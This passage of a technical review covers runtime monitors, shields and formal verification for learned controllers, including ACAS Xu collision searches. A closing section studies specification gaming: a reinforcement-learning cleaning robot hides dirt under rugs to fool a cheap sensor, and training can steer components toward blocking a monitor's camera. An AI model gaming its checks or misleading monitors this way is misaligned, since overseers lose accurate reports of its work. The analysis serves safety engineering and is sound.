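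Jäger and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first in simulation and then on hardware. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. The monitor must decide in every period, so an engineer has to plan for the slowest decision, which could take longer than the maximum measured in these tests.

### Checking each plan when the fallback is unverified

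Both methods assume a fallback that engineers have verified, but a group of aircraft or robots may not have one. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by checking individual plans. In each period, the learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback, which can be a neural network, adds a sequence of recovery commands to follow it. The monitor simulates the whole plan and accepts it if the plant stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, as a car can when parked.

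If the plan passes, the monitor executes the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed. The monitor therefore always has a safe plan stored, provided it had one at the start. A bad fallback makes the monitor reject more plans and interrupt the learned controller more often, but it cannot make the plant unsafe.

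In one simulation, 12 robots crossed to the opposite side of a circle. The monitor rejected ten proposed plans, all the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a permitted minimum of 1.7. Another simulation used F-16 aircraft with neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other without the monitor. With the monitor and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft, which together have 240 state variables, came no closer than 1,500.5 feet.

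These narrow margins help performance but depend heavily on the model's accuracy. In the F-16 tests, the monitor used the same equations as the simulated aircraft, so a margin of half a foot was enough. Allowing for errors would enlarge the sets of possible positions, especially for long plans, because a stored list of commands does not correct drift.

Simulation speed may also be a problem. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could check only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft between decisions. Checking longer recovery plans would require faster code or several processors.

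### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the monitor in the original Simplex design disabled any controller that proposed an unrecoverable command, and the controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is suitable for a faulty upgrade, but a learned controller that makes occasional mistakes would soon be disabled too, so most recent designs return control automatically.

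The simplest rule returns control to the learned controller as soon as the takeover condition no longer holds, but this can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The fallback moves the plant slightly away from the edge, the learned controller moves it back, and the cycle may repeat every few periods. The plant remains safe because the monitor applies the recoverability rule in every period, but the alternation can wear out actuators and prevent the plant from completing its task. Hobbs and colleagues add that passengers may find abrupt interventions unpleasant.

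The proof can also fail if the fallback has internal state. For example, a landing sequence that restarts at every takeover may never finish. The engineer should treat this internal state as part of the plant's state when deciding which states are recoverable.

Hysteresis keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. One method that Phan and colleagues cite returns control only if the plant would stay safe for two periods whatever the learned controller did. For the car at 20 m/s with a period of 0.1 seconds, the fallback would take over if the gap were below 36.0 m, but the learned controller would get control back only if the gap were at least 38.7 m.

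Phan and colleagues use a wider margin for a simulated rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the monitor switches to the fallback if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The 0.4 m difference is the distance the rover covers in five periods at full speed, so the fallback does not take over again for at least four periods.

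Their other rule simulates the trained network and returns control to it only if the simulation predicts no takeover within a set time. They use it for a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with diabetes. The fallback switches off the pump, but it cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to act before blood sugar is low. The guarantee does not depend on the particular network, even though the return rule does, because a wrong prediction only leads to another takeover.

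Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the fallback is in control, with a large penalty for unrecoverable commands. A network trained without such penalties may learn to rely on the monitor. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs. In a separate test without the monitor, the network produced an unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 runs before this retraining and in 8 afterwards. The rover reached its target in 865 runs before retraining and 970 afterwards.

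An alternative to switching is a safety filter, which changes the controller's output only as much as needed to keep the plant safe. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters intervene smoothly and so eliminate rapid alternation. Jäger and colleagues disagree, arguing that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which also wears out actuators. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to a noisy sensor. A filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every period, while a switch only compares a few numbers.

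### Shields for discrete actions

If the learned component chooses from a list of actions, the monitor can check each action separately. An action filter derived from a formal specification is called a shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the network chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. Every 0.5 seconds it can choose to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake. Accelerating requires a gap of 47.0 m, so it is unsafe, but the other two actions are safe. A pre-shield would offer the network only those two. A post-shield would let the network choose any of the three, and if the network chose to accelerate, the shield would substitute a safe action, such as braking.

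A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the network, which can pick the safe action that best suits its task, but the training method has to support a changing list of allowed actions. A post-shield works with any network, but the engineer has to choose the replacement action, and a poor one can disrupt the task. If the replacement is always the same fallback, a post-shield works like a Simplex monitor.

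Many shields work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a simplified model. The risk is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the component takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, a pre-shield allows only the least risky ones, so the component can always act, but the threshold no longer applies.

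A low threshold doesn't guarantee a low overall risk, because the calculation assumes that the component behaves as safely as possible after the current action. An optimising component may instead take another risk at every step. With a threshold of 5 per cent, which Pranger and Könighofer use in a code example, the shield would allow 14 consecutive actions that each carry an independent 5 per cent risk, giving a 51 per cent chance of failure overall. To prevent this, an engineer can set the threshold to zero where the plant allows it, or give the component a total risk budget that each risky action reduces.

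The guarantee also depends on the model of the surroundings. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stop when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

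Georgescu and colleagues detect such violations during operation and repair the specification automatically. Their method first weakens the assumption that proved false. If no controller can then satisfy all the safety rules, the method weakens the rules too. This keeps the shield working, but under a weakened rule the pump may still let the mine flood or ignite the gas. An engineer should decide in advance which rules the repair may weaken.

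### The monitor as the trusted core

Critics can object that a Simplex design only moves the problem from trusting the network to trusting the monitor, its sensors and its model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues phrase the objection as "who checks the checker?" and note that adding a second monitor to check the first would raise the same question.

The usual reply is that the trusted part is much easier to verify than the network. It consists of a switching rule and a simple fallback, and it doesn't have to perform the task well. According to Sha, engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex software can't corrupt it, that it always runs on time, and that it keeps working despite every fault the design allows for. In a small example of separation, Damare and colleagues ran their network on a remote computer and the monitor inside the power simulator. The network's replies took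 longer than one control period to arrive, but the monitor's location let it check each late command against the current state.

This reply is convincing for the software but less so for the model. Suppose the car's monitor assumes braking at 6 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 4 m/s². The monitor hands over to the fallback when the gap falls to 36.0 m at 20 m/s, and the car hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h, even though the monitor, the network and the fallback have all worked correctly.

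The engineer can allow for such errors by basing the rule on the weakest braking the car might have. The required gap is then about 53.0 m, or 54.0 m if the distance sensor can be off by up to 1 m. With this larger gap, the fallback will often take over on a dry road when there is no danger. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the machine. A lift door that opens unnecessarily does little harm, but pilots may switch off a system that takes control without good reason.

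A comparison with a more detailed model can show whether the margin is realistic. Damare and colleagues derived their switching rule from a simplified model and compared that model with a detailed power simulator. With only the solar panels connected, the voltages in the two models differed by at most 0.08 per cent. The monitor had switched 0.46 per cent below the limit, so the margin was large enough to cover this difference. However, they compared the models only under the fallback's control, and the detailed model was itself a simulation.

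Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking whether each sensor reading is plausible and whether every component still sends its regular signal. Without such checks, a failed navigation sensor could make an automatic ground-collision avoidance system steer an aircraft into the ground. The monitor also needs a safe response for when a sensor fails these checks. A car can often brake without knowing the exact distance to an obstacle, but an aircraft without an attitude reading may have no safe manoeuvre.

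The problem is greatest when the monitor relies on another neural network for perception. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as clear and the recoverability rule permits acceleration. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the model that later checks use. They propose that perception components report their uncertainty, and output "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the monitor can respond cautiously. This helps only if the network reports high uncertainty when it makes an error. To detect a pedestrian that the network has missed with high confidence, the car needs a sensor, such as radar, that does not share the camera's errors.

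## Verifying the trained network within its limits

A runtime monitor needs a rule for rejecting dangerous outputs, and some plants have no simple rule. For example, an aircraft avoiding another must be free to turn left or right, because either turn may prevent a collision or cause one. When safety depends on which permitted output the network gives, and nothing else in the system corrects a bad choice, the engineer has to verify the trained network itself. This step adds nothing for hazards that an all-outputs proof or a common certificate already covers.

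### Bounding the output

Output-range analysis calculates which outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs. The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer, and a tiny network shows why the result can be too wide. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Two identical units (artificial neurons) each compute $\max(0,x)$, a function known as ReLU, and the output is their difference:

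$$y = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x).$$

The output is the difference between two units that always have the same value, so it is always 0. Interval analysis does not account for the values being equal. It bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

Linear bound propagation retains some of this information by enclosing each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For these inputs, ReLU lies below $(x+1)/2$ and above $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the output satisfies

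$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x = \frac12 + \left(\frac12 - \alpha\right)x .$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, the $x$ cancels and the bound is 1/2. With $\alpha$ at 0 or 1, the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. Current verifiers search for good slopes automatically and run the calculation on graphics processors (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. Both units return $x$ when $x$ is at least 0 and return 0 when $x$ is negative, so their difference is exactly 0 in each case. In a larger network, the verifier splits the input range or fixes whether a unit is on or off, bounds each part, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. It stops when every part satisfies the property or when it finds an actual input that violates it.

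A constraint solver can get the same answer from exact equations for the network that include an on/off variable for each unit. The tiny network has four on/off combinations. The two with one unit on and the other off are possible only at $x = 0$, where the output is still 0. Each added unit doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 300 units has about $2\times10^{90}$, and the solver must rule out large groups of them at once.

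If a clip already caps the network's output, the output's range is known without verification tools. These tools can still check how the output depends on the input, for example whether the network always brakes when the gap is short. But checking single decisions doesn't show that the plant stays safe. That requires verifying the closed loop, including how the plant responds and what the network commands next, which is harder.

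### Following the loop forward

Forward reachability encloses, step by step, every state the plant could reach, so it has to bound the network's outputs over a whole set of states at each step. Here too, intervals can lose the relation between two quantities. Suppose a state $x$ starts between −1 and 1 and changes by $u = -0.5x$ at every step. The true state halves each time, but a box calculation that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately adds a range of ±1 to a range of ±0.5 and gets ±1.5. After ten steps, the true state is within 0.001 of zero, while the box has grown to about ±58.

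A cap on the output slows this growth. With $u$ limited to ±0.2, the box can grow by only 0.2 per step, no matter how poor the analysis of the network is, so it reaches 3 after ten steps. That is still far too wide to show that the state settles.

Better tools keep track of how the controller's output depends on the state. Akinwande and colleagues join all the time steps into one large graph, with linear bounds on both the plant's equations and the network's units. Their algorithm can then carry relations from one step to the next, and it can split either a unit or a plant state when the bounds are too loose. This method significantly improved on earlier tools.

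Most forward proofs cover only a fixed time, but an engineer can sometimes cover a longer task by dividing it into modes and joining the short proofs for each mode. Suppose a warehouse robot has one network for corridors and another for corners. One proof shows that a robot entering a corridor within 30 cm of the centre line leaves it within 20 cm. Another shows that a robot entering a corner within 20 cm leaves it within 30 cm. If the proofs also match in speed and heading, they cover any route that alternates between such corridors and corners, however long. The engineer must separately check the logic that switches between the networks, because the proofs don't cover a robot that uses the corridor network in a corner.

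### Searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its original design stored the advice in a large lookup table, and researchers later proposed neural networks that compressed the table by a factor of 1,000. An early prototype has 45 networks with 300 units each. The previous command and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Once a second, that network chooses one of five commands: a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

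These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but most studies checked single decisions, such as whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft (the intruder) approaches from straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft would not collide. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a protected aircraft that also keeps a constant speed and follows every command instantly and exactly. These favourable assumptions rule out sensor noise and slow pilots as causes of a collision.

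Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks. All states in one grid cell lead to the same command, so a program can find that command by running the network once, without analysing its layers. This works for a network of any size, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables.

The search then ran backwards from the collisions, which Bak and Tran defined as states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. They divided these states into 1,267,200 partitions by position, heading, the two speeds, the previous command and whether the vertical separation was changing. For each partition, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It kept only the grid cells in which a network would have given the required command, and repeated the step from those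 cells. If no cells remained, no encounter could lead to that partition. If the search reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path to a collision.

Rounding can create collisions that the original networks would avoid, so Bak and Tran replayed each path without rounding. If the aircraft then missed each other, they refined the grid and searched again. At first they didn't need to refine it, because the coarse starting grid, with cells 500 feet wide, produced paths on which the original networks also failed, usually in under a minute.

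In one of these encounters, a fast intruder comes into range and the network commands a turn at once, but the protected aircraft is too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix this. In another, the protected aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back and causes the collision. Every command in both encounters was on the approved list. In a third, the command changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the failure.

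They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. With a finer grid and the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search found no collision. This proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proven range starts at about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner normally flies. At 964 feet per second, the original networks could cause a collision.

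The proof applies only to the rounded system, so developers could rely on it only if they built the rounding into the aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.4 seconds, possibly between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

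The comparison test used 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft were at the same height, each batch produced about 17 collisions on average, typically between a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. The fastest protected aircraft in these collisions was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the protected aircraft flying at 882 feet per second. When the vertical separation was changing, a batch produced only 0.07 collisions on average, so a single batch would probably have had none.

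The backward step was exact here because the aircraft's motion is linear while a command is held. This step is harder for nonlinear plants. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines new methods for the backward search with a forward search, and the combination performed better than earlier reachability analysis.

### Proofs without a time limit

In their cruise-control example, Teuber and colleagues use differential dynamic logic to prove that an envelope of actions is safe. They then check only that the network's actions stay inside this envelope for every state in an invariant set, which the same proof supplies. The check does not follow the plant from step to step, so errors do not accumulate and the guarantee has no time limit.

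Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the envelope usually has curved boundaries. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that encloses each curve between straight segments and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. When the verifier reports a violation, the tool checks it against the exact curve, since the violation may exist only in the approximation.

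They applied this to networks for a vertical version of the collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network, so they could verify the networks one by one against an envelope from earlier work. For intruders in level flight, the networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and verification took about 20 minutes for each. The other six failed, and the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list every region of failure, finding between 5,259 and 49,428 in each. In one of these regions, the previous advisory was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

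The whole system is not necessarily safe even though two networks passed, because their next advisory may switch control to a network that failed. The analysis also left out "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search found failures in the two passing networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

The method was also useful for a simulated airship, whose trained controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. However, the engineer needs a proven envelope before using the method, and for many plants nobody has derived one.

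Imitating a controller that tolerates small errors also avoids a time limit. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* bounds the network's error using the spacing of its training examples and how quickly the outputs of the network and the imitated controller can change with the state. If the difference between the outputs changes by at most 2 per unit of state, and every state is within 0.01 of an example, the error at any state is at most 0.02 larger than at the nearest example. Covering the states this densely is practical only for plants with few state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis needs $10^8$ examples for four state variables, the number in the paper's simulated chemical reactor, and $10^{24}$ for twelve.

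### Repairing a controller that fails

The repair method of Kresse and colleagues works backwards from a possible violation, because the action responsible may come several steps earlier. It first tries other actions at the last step before the violation. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows one more safe step than before. It also records regions from which no available action can prevent a violation, so that later searches can stop when they reach one. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell of the state space, so a solver finally looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs.

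Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers in this way and proved that each would always remain safe behind a lead car driving at constant speed. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. On a smaller version of the task, recording the hopeless regions reduced the average time for repair and verification from 163 to 29 seconds, and supplying them all in advance reduced it to 3 seconds. A competing method that only retrained the controllers never achieved a perfect safety record, even in tests.

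Another controller, for a car avoiding an obstacle, had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs. The verifier still found a possible violation after three steps, and the repair changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The violation may have been a real but rare failure, or the verifier may have overestimated where the car could go. The repair made the controller certifiable in either case, but changing a controller because of a false alarm may needlessly reduce its performance.

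### Statistical certificates

A thousand independent runs without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.46 per cent. For many networks, however, only a statistical statement of this kind is available.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make such tests part of training. They train a network on a set of scenarios, test it on new random ones and add any failures to the training set. Once the network passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat. The final certificate gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of scenarios break a safety constraint or fall short of a set performance level within a fixed time. In a simple test of fixed size, 459 runs without a failure are enough for this claim, since $0.99^{459}$ is just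 below 0.01.

The tests covered a pole balanced on a cart and a quadcopter with 12 state variables. The certified regions had 6 and 224 times the volume of those proved for a conventional linear controller. Because these volumes are in 4 and 12 dimensions, both factors correspond to an average growth of about 57 per cent along each axis. Four networks trained with standard methods failed in 5 to 48 per cent of quadcopter scenarios, even in the smaller region.

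When a real quadcopter flew in wind from a large fan, the conventional controller failed, while both statistically verified networks completed the course. The conventional controller's mathematical proof assumed a linear model that did not match the aircraft well. The networks' statistical certificate also depends on a model, in this case a more realistic simulator.

A failure rate of 1 per cent is far too high for most safety-critical machines. In the random tests of ACAS Xu with both aircraft at the same height, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision. A system with that failure rate would pass a 459-run test more than 99 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 460,000 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. The result would apply only to scenarios drawn the same way as the test scenarios.

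### The size of network and plant within reach

The size that engineers can verify depends mainly on the claim they want to prove.

| Claim | Network size | Plant size | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output near one given input | Up to hundreds of thousands of units | No plant involved | Covers a tiny part of the input range |
| Safe closed loop for a few seconds | Under 1,000 units | Up to 12 state variables | Usually a small set of starting states |
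| Safe closed loop for all time, using an envelope | 270 units | A few state variables | Needs a proven envelope |
| Safe closed loop with rounded inputs | Any size that runs quickly | About 5 variables | The rounding must be part of the controller |
| Failure in at most 1% of scenarios | Any size that runs quickly | 12 state variables tested | Depends on the simulator and the sampling |

The figures for a few seconds of closed-loop safety come from an annual competition in which four tools attempted 12 tasks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). All four proved in a few seconds or less that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The quadcopter task was much harder, with 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 units. One tool proved in 33 seconds that the quadcopter reaches and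 holds the right height within a five-second run. Another needed 58 minutes and had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 parts. A third succeeded only after shrinking the original set to a hundredth of its width along each of six axes.

The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. No tool could verify a spacecraft-docking controller with only four state variables, although the simulations looked safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Frequent control decisions also make verification harder, because errors accumulate at every step. The tools in this competition solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, so they improved mainly in speed.

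Changing the controller can help more than improving the verifier. Kresse and colleagues used controllers that assign one action to each cell, and certified three of them all the way to docking in a task from this competition. Changing how a network is trained can also make it faster to verify. One tool took 412 seconds to verify a normally trained navigation network, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

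Whether a network passes verification can depend on how the control loop is modeled. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network updates the command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modeled the network as acting continuously and found a violation. Engineers should therefore check that the verified model uses the machine's real timing.

Tools that analyse a network without a plant can handle far larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools, the best of which solved 3,164 problems in the main track. One set of problems used an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but tested only whether changing pixels in given images could alter the result. Nine tasks with two to six state variables were more relevant to control, because they required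 a tool to check a learned safety certificate over the whole permitted range of states.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, an early prototype made 955, and Nnenum, the verifier inside Teuber and colleagues' tool, made 58. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers had an AI write the code. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact. An engineer can replay a reported failure on the real network, but there is no equally simple way to check a reported proof. Running a second, independently written verifier helps, and some researchers are developing verifiers that produce a proof for a separate program to check.

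## Testing whether the learned component can exploit what the limits leave open

A learned component may cause harm within its limits even when every proof is correct. A gap is harmful behaviour that satisfies the constraints as written or as modelled. Tests for faults often miss gaps because faults occur at random, while training searches the permitted behaviours for whatever scores best.

### Why training finds gaps that faults miss

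Training makes whatever outputs scored well more frequent, whereas a corrupted memory cell has no bias towards harmful outputs.

Suppose a component picks one of 81 modes ten times a second, and one series of five choices damages the machine. Random choices would take about 3.5 billion decisions on average to produce it, or 11 years of operation. But if each correct choice raises the training score a little, a training method can find the choices one at a time, in at most 405 trials (81 modes at each of five positions). If the score rises only after the complete series, the method has nothing to guide it and does little better than chance. Training is therefore most likely to find gaps that raise the score gradually, such as the crane arm's resonance, where every push enlarges the sway.

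A score can encourage harm without rewarding it directly, if it leaves the harm out and a harmful shortcut scores well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. A stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. The paper concludes that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at optimising or planning.

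### A short menu allows a vast number of behaviours

A list of modes looks easy to test because it is short. The simulated quadcopter of Tsai and colleagues has 81 settings, keeps each for 0.1 seconds and flies for 10 seconds, so it makes 100 choices per flight. The number of possible sequences is

$$81^{100} \approx 10^{191}.$$

The ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran analysed choose among only five commands, once a second. A 159-second encounter still allows $5^{159}$, or about $10^{111}$, command sequences, which is far too many to test individually.

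Slower switching reduces the number of possible sequences, but not by enough to test them all. If the quadcopter had to keep each setting for half a second, about $10^{38}$ sequences would remain. Tsai and colleagues also tested this longer hold and found that it lost much of the improvement in accuracy.

These counts overstate the variety, since many sequences produce almost the same flight and most may be harmless, but they show how little a test of single outputs covers. Confirming that each of the 81 settings is stable by itself covers only the 81 sequences that never switch. Even testing all 6,561 ordered pairs of settings would not be enough, because each switch could leave the aircraft slightly worse off than the one before.

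An all-outputs proof covers every sequence without listing them. The quadcopter's common certificate covers all $10^{191}$ sequences with only 81 inequalities, one per setting. A runtime check that examines one command at a time can also cover every sequence, but only if it keeps the plant inside an invariant set, as the recoverability rule does.

### What a proof depends on

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that produce a quantitative safety guarantee from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in that world model or bounds the probability that it fails to.

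For the quadcopter, the world model is the linear equation for the tracking error, the specification is a list of 14 error bounds, and the verifier is the solver and the theorem. Changing any of the three can change the result. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier researchers had both proved and disproved the correctness of one set of vertical collision-avoidance networks. Both results can be right because each applied only to special cases.

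Gaps have five main sources, which call for different tests.

| Source of the gap | Example | Where the error lies | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard missing from the specification | A car holds the right speed but wears out its throttle | Specification | Reward an adversary for damage that the safe set leaves out |
| Effects that build up over time | A tank overfills through small, permitted adjustments | Specification, if it limits each output but not the total | Run much longer than a normal task |
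| Wrong plant model | A wet road weakens the brakes | World model | Vary mass, friction, actuator strength and delay |
| Monitor that can be misled | A robot arm blocks the camera's view of an obstacle | World model, which assumes accurate sensing | Let the adversary affect what the sensors measure |
| Implementation that differs from the proof | The proof assumes continuous control, but the computer updates 50 times a second | Verifier, which analysed a different system | Run the deployed code on the deployed hardware |

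A wrong plant model is more dangerous with an optimising component than with a simple one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ten decisions a second and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, this lower bound is 96 per cent after an hour but only 42 per cent after a day. The formula also requires $\epsilon$ to hold whatever the component does. An estimate from ordinary operation gives no bound for a component that steers towards states where the model is wrong. Training in a simulator can teach a component to do this if the simulator's errors make an impossible manoeuvre score well.

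A monitor is vulnerable in a similar way, because the learned component's actions can change what the monitor measures. For the robot arm in the table, if positions that happen to block the camera's view lead to fewer interruptions and a higher score, training will make those positions more common, even if the learned component has no concept of a camera.

### An agent that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a monitor can be misled. Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot moves around a room of 25 squares, four with dirt and one with a bin. Its six actions are four moves, a vacuum action that picks up dirt or drops it into the bin, and an action that covers dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor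 counts the squares that look clean.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies in 20 random rooms. One hid the dirt under rugs and reached the maximum sensor score of 24 every time, although it delivered nothing to the bin. The other delivered an average of 3.6 pieces to the bin and had an average score of 23.9.

Osei then trained a network on the sensor score, with an extra signal to guide the robot towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 training runs in one fixed room, the robot delivered nothing and covered two pieces of dirt, for a score of 23. An untouched room scores 20, so a third dirty square must also have registered as clean. The robot had apparently picked up that piece and kept it, although Osei's tally for this run records only two gaming events. The robot needed only permitted actions to cover the dirt or keep it.

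To stop them, Osei subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, again with a sensor score of 23. Osei writes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the tally still contains one penalised event. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have still been carrying dirt at the end.

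The timing of the penalty may be part of the reason. Picking up dirt earned 1 point immediately, while the penalty for keeping it came only at the end of the 40-step run. Training discounted future points by 5 per cent per step, so a 2-point penalty at least 14 steps away counted for less than 1 point gained immediately. Osei attributes the remaining dirt to poor navigation, which is also plausible.

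A constraint that blocks a shortcut, such as this penalty, does not by itself teach the intended task. The robot also learned from recordings of genuine cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, because a robot exploring at random finds the rug easily but seldom completes a delivery. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's real cleaning performance fell back towards that of the robot without penalties.

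Osei also proves an exact relation for this simulation:

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{deliveries} + \text{gaming events}.$$

If a hard limit stopped the run after $K$ gaming events, deliveries would be at least the gain in score minus $K$. With $K = 0$, every gain would be genuine, although a robot that did nothing would also satisfy the limit. The bound holds because dirt that no longer looks dirty can only be covered, delivered or held by the robot, which can hold only one piece at a time. Applying such a bound to a real machine would require a complete list of the ways to cheat, which few engineers have.

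A designer could have prevented the first trick by removing the rug action from the list of modes, without any penalty or retraining. The second trick uses the same vacuum action as real cleaning, so shortening the list can't prevent it without also preventing real cleaning. Only a rule about the outcome can prevent it, such as counting a square as clean only once its dirt is in the bin.

### Training inside a safety filter

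*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter replaces every action that would take the plant out of the largest set of states in which some controller can keep it safe, and leaves every other action unchanged. Many engineers expect a safety filter to reduce performance because it blocks actions that the component would otherwise learn from.

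The proof compares the best policy trained with the filter to the best policy that is safe without it. The filter never alters a safe policy's actions, so every safe policy is available during filtered training and earns the same reward as it would without the filter. Whatever policy the training produces, the actions that reach the plant form a safe policy. The two best policies therefore earn the same reward. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a plant whose behaviour does not change over time, training that always starts in a safe state, the same filter in operation as in training, and a learning method that would converge without a filter.

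This result is reassuring about performance, but it also implies that even a perfect filter doesn't prevent failures the specification omits. "Best" here means highest reward. If the most rewarding permitted policy wears out a gearbox, and nobody listed gearbox wear as a failure, successful training will produce that policy. The filter allows it because the filter is permissive, which is also why it preserves performance.

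Real filters are also imperfect. Oh and colleagues tested two on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. The car had no violations in five training runs per task with this filter. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than in training without a filter. Policies trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one.

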